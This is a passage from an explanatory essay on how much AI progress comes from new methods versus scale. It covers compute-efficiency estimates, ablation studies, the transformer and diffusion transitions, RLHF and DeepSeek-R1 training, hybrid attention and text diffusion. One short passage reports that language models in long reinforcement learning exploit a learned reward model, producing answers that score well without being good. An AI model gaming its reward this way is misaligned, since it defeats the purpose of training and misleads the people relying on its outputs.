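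No pair of models in the data shows a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. Observing one directly would have required training a 2014 design with an enormous amount of compute, which nobody did. Ho and colleagues pointed this out themselves and warned that some methods may help only large models while others stop helping as models grow.

They also acknowledged the more basic difficulty that developers tended to adopt new methods at the same time as they increased compute, so the data contain few cases of one without the other. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) showed that this could bias the result in either direction. The 2024 fit treats all models from the same year as equally well designed. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the fit credits too much to data and underestimates how fast methods improve.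 But a company with excellent methods might succeed with modest amounts of data and see no reason to buy more, in which case the fit overestimates how fast methods improve. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

A rough check suggests that the estimate may be much too high. The exponent for how loss responds to more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be nine times too high. Whitfill called this a first pass, and it probably overcorrects. Because growth compounds, cutting the rate to a ninth would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, which is less than later experiments found even with tiny models. Whitfill and two colleagues have also since estimated progress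 at about threefold a year, close to the pace he had questioned.

### Why later estimates are higher

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability by test results instead of loss. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. Models that never took the same test can then be compared. The paper's main estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

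Also in December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several score levels on a popular index of benchmarks, he tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach that level and fitted a line to these records over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

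| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, measured by loss on text | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, measured by benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, measured by benchmarks | 20 (his overall view) | 2 to 200 |

This table's range for the 2024 study comes from a recalculation with newer data and is much wider than the range in the original paper.

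These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study left out everything that happens after pre-training. Benchmark scores reflect reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, so they capture gains that the loss on Wikipedia misses. But they can also overstate the gains from new methods. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort but counted only training compute, and developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests.

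Scher was also measuring how quickly others can catch up. Once a strong model exists, a developer can train a smaller one on its answers, which is called distillation. This makes the achievement cheaper to repeat, but it doesn't show how much cheaper it would have been to get there first. Ho and colleagues' main analysis therefore excluded models they knew were distilled. Scher included them because someone worried about the spread of dangerous abilities wants to know what catching up costs in practice.

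One of his checks compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one got better results with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a reduction equivalent to about 40-fold a year. But it also wrote many more tokens per answer and cost more to run.

All of these estimates rest on little data. The 2025 version of the estimate by Ho's group depends on how much a given increase in compute improves capability, which they worked out from just 12 of Meta's Llama models. Scher's estimates for separate score levels ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold gain a year. The largest started with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. A model that used far less reached the same level about a week later, which is too little time for anyone to have invented that many improvements.

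Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the halving time for compute at six to eight months, but they are not three measurements of the same thing. One is the 2024 study, one is a guess by Amodei, and one is a calculation from the falling price of using models.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind the 2024 study now estimates that methods become about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He finds this puzzling because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look very different. The models came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient.

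He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Distillation gives a sense of how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3% as much compute to train. His other explanation is that a few methods became more valuable as developers used more compute.

### Taking the gain apart

A trend fitted to hundreds of models cannot show which inventions produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to identify them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with ablations, replacing one modern part of a network with an older one and measuring how much more compute the network then needed.

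They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each variant took to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a low bar, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 200. Most of the gains were small:

- Rescaling the numbers before each attention step instead of afterwards gave 1.87.
- A newer rule for adjusting the parameters during training (AdamW in place of plain gradient descent) gave 1.67.
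- A newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17.
- Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%.

The group next measured how these gains combine. Their baseline was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of network common for text before the transformer. It reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from an LSTM to an early transformer, gave a predicted total gain of a factor of 21.7. When the group compared a modern transformer directly with the LSTM, the gain was only a factor of 7.9.

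Four of the later improvements to the transformer showed the same effect, with a predicted gain of 3.55 and a measured gain of 1.33. Ablations overstate what each part contributed, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because an old part does more harm in a modern network than it did in the network it came from.

The group then included estimates from other studies. Mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, might give a factor of 2. Better data might give a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens might give 1.6. The overall factor is about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

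To find the missing part, they trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law to the rest. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach the easier of two loss levels, and 29 times as much to reach the harder one.

The gap widens because the two power laws have different exponents. The loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To keep up with the transformer, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

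By contrast, the early transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. The improvements made after 2017 shifted the curve a little but hardly changed its slope.

This could explain why the 2024 study found a gain of only 7.2 for the transformer. Ho and colleagues assumed that switching architecture lowered the part of the loss above the floor by the same percentage at every size, so their model gave almost the same gain at 10²² operations as at 10²⁵. If the transformer's advantage grew with scale, they would have attributed that growth to something else.

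Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They also included the change from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's, which helps more at larger scale because the two recipes differ more as compute budgets grow. They calculated the gain from this change using the Chinchilla formula, without running an experiment.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
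|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the shares use logarithms, which can be added. The top two rows make up 88% of the total. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers, many smaller inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

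### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments was about 2,400 times smaller than Chinchilla. The LSTMs all used fewer than about 10¹⁷ operations. An LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2023 model with a 3,360-fold advantage, several hundred million times more than any LSTM in the study used. Nobody knows whether its loss would follow the same curve that far.

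Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimate over such a distance. When the group changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. With a less careful way of making the same change, it ranged from 17 to over 2 million. In these tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the finding that progress was concentrated in them is firmer than the figure of 3,360. However, the tests varied only the size of the difference in slope, not its direction.

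The LSTM was also a simple one, with a single layer and none of the later refinements of the design, and it learned from only 32 tokens at a time. A two-layer version did worse at every size. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap. Longer training passages might have widened it, since all the passages were only 128 tokens long and transformers may gain more from long texts.

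The factor of 3.7 for Chinchilla's recipe has its own problems. Gundlach's group used the original Chinchilla constants instead of the refitted ones. They also assumed that developers followed Kaplan's recipe before Chinchilla, although for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture changes the slope. Some found nearly the same exponents for different designs, but a 2021 study of speech recognition found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. The increase from 7.9 to 29 adds direct evidence from language models, since it was measured rather than extrapolated. We can reasonably conclude that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, but not that it reached 352.

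The study also covers only pre-training up to 2023 and includes no experiments on data. According to Epoch AI, models kept improving after that even when training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain this improvement, because their benefits grow only when compute does. Better data seems a more likely cause.

### Why both camps cite the same study

Supporters of scaling can point out that changes to the transformer's design after 2017 seem to have mattered little. MIT FutureTech wrote in *Linkpost*, its summary of the first version of the study, that apparent algorithmic progress may be "driven by compute scaling rather than many incremental innovations". If an early transformer improves with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, a developer could have gotten most of the gain by building bigger models with the early design.

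People who stress new methods can point to the invention of the transformer. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would have performed no better than a transformer trained with hundreds of times less compute. Scaling LSTMs would still have improved them, but by much less than scaling transformers did. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. One past case is weak evidence for that forecast, but it does show that an architecture can limit what scaling achieves.

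Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most efficiency gains to the accumulation of many small improvements, with breakthroughs like the transformer playing a lesser part. The ablations are evidence against this for pre-training, because the small changes helped little and combined poorly. But if data and training after the pre-training stage produced much of the recent progress, as Epoch AI suspects, many small improvements there could still have added up to a large gain.

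The dispute affects forecasts. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth from hardware and spending by 3 to account for better methods, and conclude that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. In such a forecast, the factor of 3 would continue even if spending stopped. But it might not if much of it came from using old inventions at larger scale.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use mixture of experts and differ only in compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a constant factor of 2. A forecaster who extends the LSTM trend would therefore predict steady progress in methods even though the methods in the series never changed.

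*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme version of the problem. In the usual model, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute, so better methods always help. In the alternative, capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better methods help only up to the level that compute can support. If compute stays at 100 and the quality of methods rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If quality then rises to 200, capability stays at 10,000 until compute increases. Methods can also limit the gains from compute. If methods stay at 100 while compute rises from 100 to 200, capability doubles to 20,000, whereas it would have quadrupled to 40,000 if methods had also risen to 200.

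The paper treats the experiments by Gundlach's group as conclusive evidence against the usual model, which is too strong a reading of results from networks with at most 29 million parameters. Still, if the real relation lies somewhere between the two formulas, past progress cannot be divided uniquely into a share from scale and a share from methods, because part of the gain required both.

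## How quickly do the methods of AI change?

People who claim that AI methods change quickly tend to count replacements and additions together. In a replacement, a new component displaces an old one, which then disappears from leading systems, while in an addition, developers keep the old system and add something to it, such as another stage of training. Replacements are the bigger problem for the scaling-only view, because a company that had only scaled the old component would have fallen behind, whereas the broad version of the view is compatible with many additions.

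### What changed and what stayed

The table starts in 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest and many researchers began switching to such networks.

| Year | Change in leading systems | Replacement or addition | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep convolutional networks win at image recognition | Replacement of hand-designed image features | Gradient descent, backpropagation and convolution, all decades old |
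| 2014 | Translation programs gain attention | Addition | Recurrent networks such as the LSTM |
| 2017 | The transformer appears and soon takes over in language | Replacement of recurrent networks | Attention |
| 2021 | Diffusion models overtake GANs in image generation | Replacement of the training objective | Convolutional networks with some attention |
| 2022 | Transformers enter diffusion models | Replacement of the architecture | The diffusion objective |
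| 2022 | Training on human ratings improves language models | Addition | The transformer and pre-training |
| 2024 | Reasoning models appear | Addition | The transformer and all earlier training stages |
| 2024–25 | Mixture of experts becomes common in large models | Replacement of one kind of layer | Attention and all training stages |
| 2025–26 | Hybrids use cheaper layers in place of most attention | Partial replacement | Some full attention and all training stages |
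| 2025–26 | Companies sell language models that generate text by diffusion | No replacement so far | Usually the transformer |

Researchers have trained neural networks with backpropagation and gradient descent since at least the 1980s. Backpropagation works backwards through a network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and gradient descent uses the result to adjust each parameter so that the error falls. Attention is much newer, and some recent models have replaced part of it with layers that need less computation.

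By this count, developers have replaced the basic architecture of leading language models once since 2012. In image generators, they replaced the training objective and then the architecture within 19 months. A more detailed table would list hundreds more changes, but the ablations described in the previous section suggest that many of them made little difference.

The blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues, which found that the ten best models on every major benchmark all used transformers. This is strong evidence of stability, although "transformer" now covers designs that differ a good deal from the original.

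### Image generation changed fastest

Until 2021, the best image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, two networks train against each other, one producing pictures and the other learning to tell them from real photographs. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) noted that GAN training often collapses unless developers choose the settings carefully, and that GANs miss some of the variety in real images.

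Diffusion models still did worse than GANs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI suspected this was because researchers had spent years refining the networks used in GANs, and because GANs could sacrifice variety to make each picture more convincing.

"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" tested changes to the U-Net, the network inside the diffusion models of the time. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between stages of equal size. The best combination of changes improved FID, an image-quality score in which lower is better, from 13.2 to 10.2 on small images.

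For the second problem, they introduced guidance. At each step, a separate classifier estimates how well the unfinished picture fits the requested category, and the program nudges the picture towards a better fit. Stronger nudges make the pictures more convincing but less varied. With both improvements, FID on 256-by-256-pixel pictures reached 4.59, or 3.94 with an extra network that enlarged smaller pictures. The system could match BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN, with as few as 25 passes through the network per picture.

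Even this replacement reused parts of the method it replaced. The changes to the U-Net included a building block taken from BigGAN and more attention, arranged much as in a transformer.

GANs had not reached their limit either. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) compared a later GAN, StyleGAN-XL, with a diffusion model and found similar quality, although the GAN was faster and had only 166 million parameters to the diffusion model's 675 million. Image quality for a given network size therefore doesn't explain why developers switched to diffusion models. Dhariwal and Nichol had argued that GANs are hard to scale up and to apply to new kinds of data, while diffusion models have a stable objective and scale easily. If they were right, developers needed a new method to keep scaling.

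Next, *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* replaced the U-Net with a transformer but kept the diffusion objective. An existing program first compressed each picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells. The researchers cut this grid into patches of 2 by 2 cells and gave the resulting 256 patches to the transformer as tokens. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.27, compared with Dhariwal and Nichol's 3.94.

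They had copied nearly all their training settings from the older U-Net system, so the result did not depend on long tuning. They concluded that the assumptions about images built into the U-Net were not crucial. But some details of the transformer did matter. The network must be given the requested category and the current amount of noise, and the best way of supplying them gave an FID almost half that of a simpler way.

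According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), transformers have since replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models. Developers have kept changing the design. Some models use separate parameters for text and images but apply attention across both. *Generative Models* (2026) also describes flow-based variants, which learn a direction from noise to image. The same survey lists OpenAI's video generator Sora and recent versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion among the systems built on diffusion transformers.

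### Language models changed by addition

An LSTM's running memory has a fixed size. In 2014, researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks to let the program look back at particular words of the source sentence. The transformer, which came later, uses attention without recurrence.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reported that the transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on a standard English-to-German test. That was more than 2 points above the best earlier systems, including those that combined several models. On English to French, the transformer beat every earlier single model with less than a quarter of the training compute of the previous best. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors, while an LSTM must process them in order. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also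 seems to grow with scale, as the previous section described.

The next big change left the architecture alone. GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but continuing a text is a different task from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
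2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made answers with a high predicted score more likely.

Aschenbrenner cites the finding that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to imitate.

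These numbers measure preference, mostly on requests from OpenAI's own customers, so they aren't evidence that the small model knew as much as the large one. The new training lowered scores on some public tests of reading and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues could offset much of the loss by mixing in more pre-training. But when it had to work from a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time instead of 41%). So the extra stage made the model much more useful but had very little effect on what it had learned from text.

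### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but did not publish the details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish a training recipe, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pre-training. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what it could discover. The resulting experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned by repeating a loop:

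1. The program picks 32 questions with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with one correct result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and the final answer at the end.
3. Fixed rules give each answer a reward. Half of it depends on whether the result is correct and half on whether the answer has the right layout.
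4. The program compares each answer with the others to the same question.
5. Training makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse-than-average answers less likely. A cap limits the size of each change, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16 rewards for that question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that only correctness counts, with a reward of 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

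If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that question. The loop therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, and this initial ability has to come from pre-training.

The researchers ran 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem 16 times and only the most common answer counted. The architecture and pre-training stayed the same, and only the parameter values changed.

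Over the same period the answers grew much longer, although no rule rewarded length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and it used the word "wait" far more often in such passages. Part of the higher score therefore came from more test-time compute. Both score and length jumped after about 8,200 rounds, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

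R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through more training stages to correct this. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on a small set of examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it again on about 800,000 selected samples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would like. A reward for keeping to one language made R1 slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept the reward to make the answers easier to read.

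### A new method or more of an old one?

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the hundredfold increases in compute between earlier GPT models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search.

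Epoch AI attributes this to new techniques for training reasoning models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for all later training. The new techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training can instead spend $20 million and the same $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

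These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went into experiments. New methods can therefore reduce the compute used in the final run but take a lot of compute to find.

One reading of this episode is that a new method beat scale. DeepSeek raised a mathematics score fivefold without changing the network or its pre-training, and OpenAI improved on its largest model with a cheaper one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If scale were the only source of progress, there should have been little progress in those years.

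The other reading is that developers found a new quantity to scale. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and InstructGPT had already used it in 2022. DeepSeek's algorithm is a simplified version of the one behind InstructGPT. Jerry Tworek, who helped to build o1 at OpenAI, gives some support to this reading in *前OpenAI研究副总裁*, an interview that 许 (Xu Chao) published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Tworek says o1 and its successor o3 came from increasing reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude, after the company's chief scientist gave his team more processors.

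Supporters of this reading can add that scaling up pre-training still worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much test results improve with more pre-training. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as this trend predicted. Developers had simply found ways to get gains with less compute in later stages of training. Eight models from one company are weak evidence for the trend, but the result does count against the idea that progress from pre-training had stalled with GPT-4.5.

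Quantity alone doesn't explain the change, though. Tworek also says that attempts to combine reinforcement learning with language models brought no large gains for a long time, because of problems with the data, algorithms and experimental design. DeepSeek's paper describes one such problem. If a reward model judges the answers, as with InstructGPT, a language model in long training tends to find answers that score well without being good. The researchers therefore used fixed rules to score answers on reasoning tasks. In the last stage of R1's training, they needed a model of human preferences, but they used it for only 400 of 1,700 rounds because longer use risked the same problem.

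Scaling up the 2022 method with more compute would probably have reached that limit quickly. Developers had to change where the reward came from before they had a method worth scaling. This is strong evidence against the strict version of the scaling view. The broad version can still be defended if rewards from automatic checking count as a known method, but few people in 2022 could have known how much they would add.

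By one estimate, compute for reinforcement learning had recently been growing tenfold every four months. Like Ord, Epoch AI thought this pace could not continue once reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. It therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, which would bring back the old trend.

### What leading models use in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their best models, so most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download. Many of these use mixture of experts. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA describes a model in which some layers contain 128 small networks, or experts. For each token, the model chooses 6 of these and also uses 2 experts that all tokens share. It has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion of them for each token. According to *The Last Architecture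 Designed by Hand*, over 60% of leading models released in 2025 use mixture of experts.

Other changes are meant to reduce the computation and memory that attention needs. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons each time it runs, while a text of a million tokens needs about half a trillion. The model must also store information about every earlier token. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts this at roughly 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model with a million tokens, more than most single processors can hold.

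Sparse attention reduces the work by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek has used a form of it since its V3.2 model of 2025. The method depends on picking the right tokens, since the model cannot use information from a token it skipped.

Linear attention goes further and removes the need to look back at individual tokens. In full attention, the weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), where q and k are lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. Linear attention replaces this with φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ), where φ is a fixed function applied to each list separately. Because φ(qᵢ) is the same for every earlier token, the program can take it out of the sum. It then needs only two running totals:

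S = Σ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ and z = Σ φ(kⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the information that token j passes on. The model multiplies S by φ(qᵢ) and divides by φ(qᵢ) · z to get its output. If each list has d numbers, S has d² entries and z has d. With d = 128, S and z together have 16,512 numbers, however long the text is.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is equivalent to a recurrent network with a memory of exactly this size. So recurrence, which the transformer dropped in 2017, has returned in a form that developers can train efficiently.

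State-space layers also keep a fixed-size memory. They update it at each token with a learned rule for how much to retain and how much to add. S4, which de Freitas mentioned in 2022, was an early example, and Mamba-2 is in use now.

### What hybrids gain and lose

Linear attention has a fixed-size memory, so it has to drop details from a long text. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that it does about as well as full attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving a particular item from earlier in the text. Developers therefore build hybrids. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes the simplest kind, in which some layers keep full attention and the rest use linear attention.

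In the scaling curves fitted in *Every Attention Matters*, hybrids of linear and full attention reached a lower loss than plain transformers for the same training compute. A design with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer did well at large compute budgets. Hybrids also matched or beat full attention at retrieval in the study. These results come from researchers who were building hybrid models themselves.

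*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested smaller models and found smaller gains. With 340 million parameters, the best hybrid beat the transformer by 1.2 percentage points. The kind of linear layer in that hybrid had not been the best on its own, and the ranking also changed at 1.3 billion parameters. Tests of a new layer in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to its value in a larger system.

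The clearest benefit is speed. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models mostly alternate mixture-of-experts layers with Mamba-2 layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that a few attention layers remain so that information can pass accurately between any two tokens. The largest model has 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it generates text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen-3.5, with similar accuracy. The test used 8,000-token prompts and 64,000-token answers, conditions in which Mamba-2's fixed-size memory helps most.

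NVIDIA ran these tests itself, using one program for its own model and another for its rivals. The models also differ in size and in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the hybrid design. NVIDIA claims only that Nemotron matches its rivals on quality. Hybrids like this one reduce the computation needed for long answers, which helps reasoning models, but nobody has yet shown that hybrids can do anything plain transformers cannot.

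### What text diffusion gains and loses

Most text-diffusion models learn to fill in missing tokens instead of removing noise from an image. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in each text. To write, the model starts with placeholders and replaces several on each pass. Most current versions work in blocks of perhaps 4 to 32 tokens, finishing one block before starting the next. The network is usually a transformer, so text diffusion competes with next-token generation but largely keeps the same architecture.

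The main drawback of text diffusion is the amount of compute needed for training. A widely cited study found that it needed about 16 times as much as ordinary training to reach the same loss. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* tested this with about 1,700 models. Part of the gap came from the older study's scoring, which assumed that models fill in tokens in random order. In practice, they start with the tokens they predict with the most confidence, and scoring them in that order reduced the gap to 12.8 times.

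Working in blocks and splitting the network into two parts reduced it further, to 7.8 times for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 times for blocks of 8 and 3.0 times for blocks of 4. But smaller blocks reduce the advantage of diffusion, because the model generates fewer tokens at once. With blocks of a single token, it would be an ordinary left-to-right model.

The LSTM's disadvantage grew with scale, but in the study's fitted curves, the disadvantage of diffusion over whole texts stays nearly constant. Loss falls in proportion to C^−0.062 for ordinary models and C^−0.066 for diffusion, where C is training compute. At these rates, diffusion would catch up only at around 10³⁷ operations, far beyond any possible training run. The largest budget in the fits was 10²⁰ operations, so it is uncertain whether the disadvantage stays nearly constant at the scale of leading models.

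In return, diffusion models generate text faster. When an ordinary model serves a single user, the processor spends most of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. A diffusion model uses that time to work on many tokens at once. If a company already serves many users together, the processor has less idle time and the advantage shrinks.

Google's experimental DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, shows the trade-off clearly because Google built it on an existing model. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* gives Google's own comparison with an ordinary model of the same size. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* describes another test of quality, iLLaDA, which ByteDance and Renmin University trained from scratch. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based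 language reasoning model* lists scores for Mercury 2, a commercial model from the start-up Inception, beside those of several fast models.

| Diffusion model | Ordinary model | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4, same size | 1,107 tokens a second against 303 | Lower on every test shown |
| iLLaDA, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Not compared | 63.9 against 63.3 after pre-training, 67.1 against 77.1 after further training |
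| Mercury 2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 seconds for an answer against 14.4 | 74 against 90 on science questions, 91 against 78 on AIME |

The iLLaDA paper attributes the model's weaker final score to a lack of reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had received. That seems plausible, since the two models were level before this stage. But Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so a diffusion model that matches it in 2026 is still well behind the best ordinary models.

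In October 2026, Inception released Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times larger than its first model. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* claims that Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while running 4 to 8 times faster. Constantin (2026) points out in *Inception's Mercury 3* that these are the company's own measurements. The models in the comparison are also built for speed, and Inception does not claim that Mercury 3 matches the most capable models.

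Developers can combine next-token generation and diffusion. *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (2026) adds a diffusion part to an already trained next-token model. The result keeps 98.7% of the original model's quality and writes 2.42 times as fast, though quality falls further at higher speeds. The model in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) can switch between the two methods. With 8 billion parameters, it produced text four times as fast as an ordinary model of the same size, with similar accuracy.

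## What do critics say that scaling cannot supply?

Critics of the scaling-only view disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks that language models lack a way to predict the physical world. Rich Sutton and Jerry Tworek want systems that go on learning while people use them. Ilya Sutskever and François Chollet object to how many examples today's models need, and Gary Marcus objects to their lack of explicit symbols and rules. Most of these critics have founded companies to work on a remedy, so they have money at stake, like the heads of the large AI companies.

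### Predicting the physical world

LeCun argues that text carries too little information about the world. As Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he told a Paris audience in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

Rough arithmetic supports part of this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes pass on about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about 4 bytes each, drawn from a large part of the internet, has processed about the same amount. But what the eyes see changes little from one moment to the next, so bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

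The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun as saying that language models are becoming really good at generating code, "but it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

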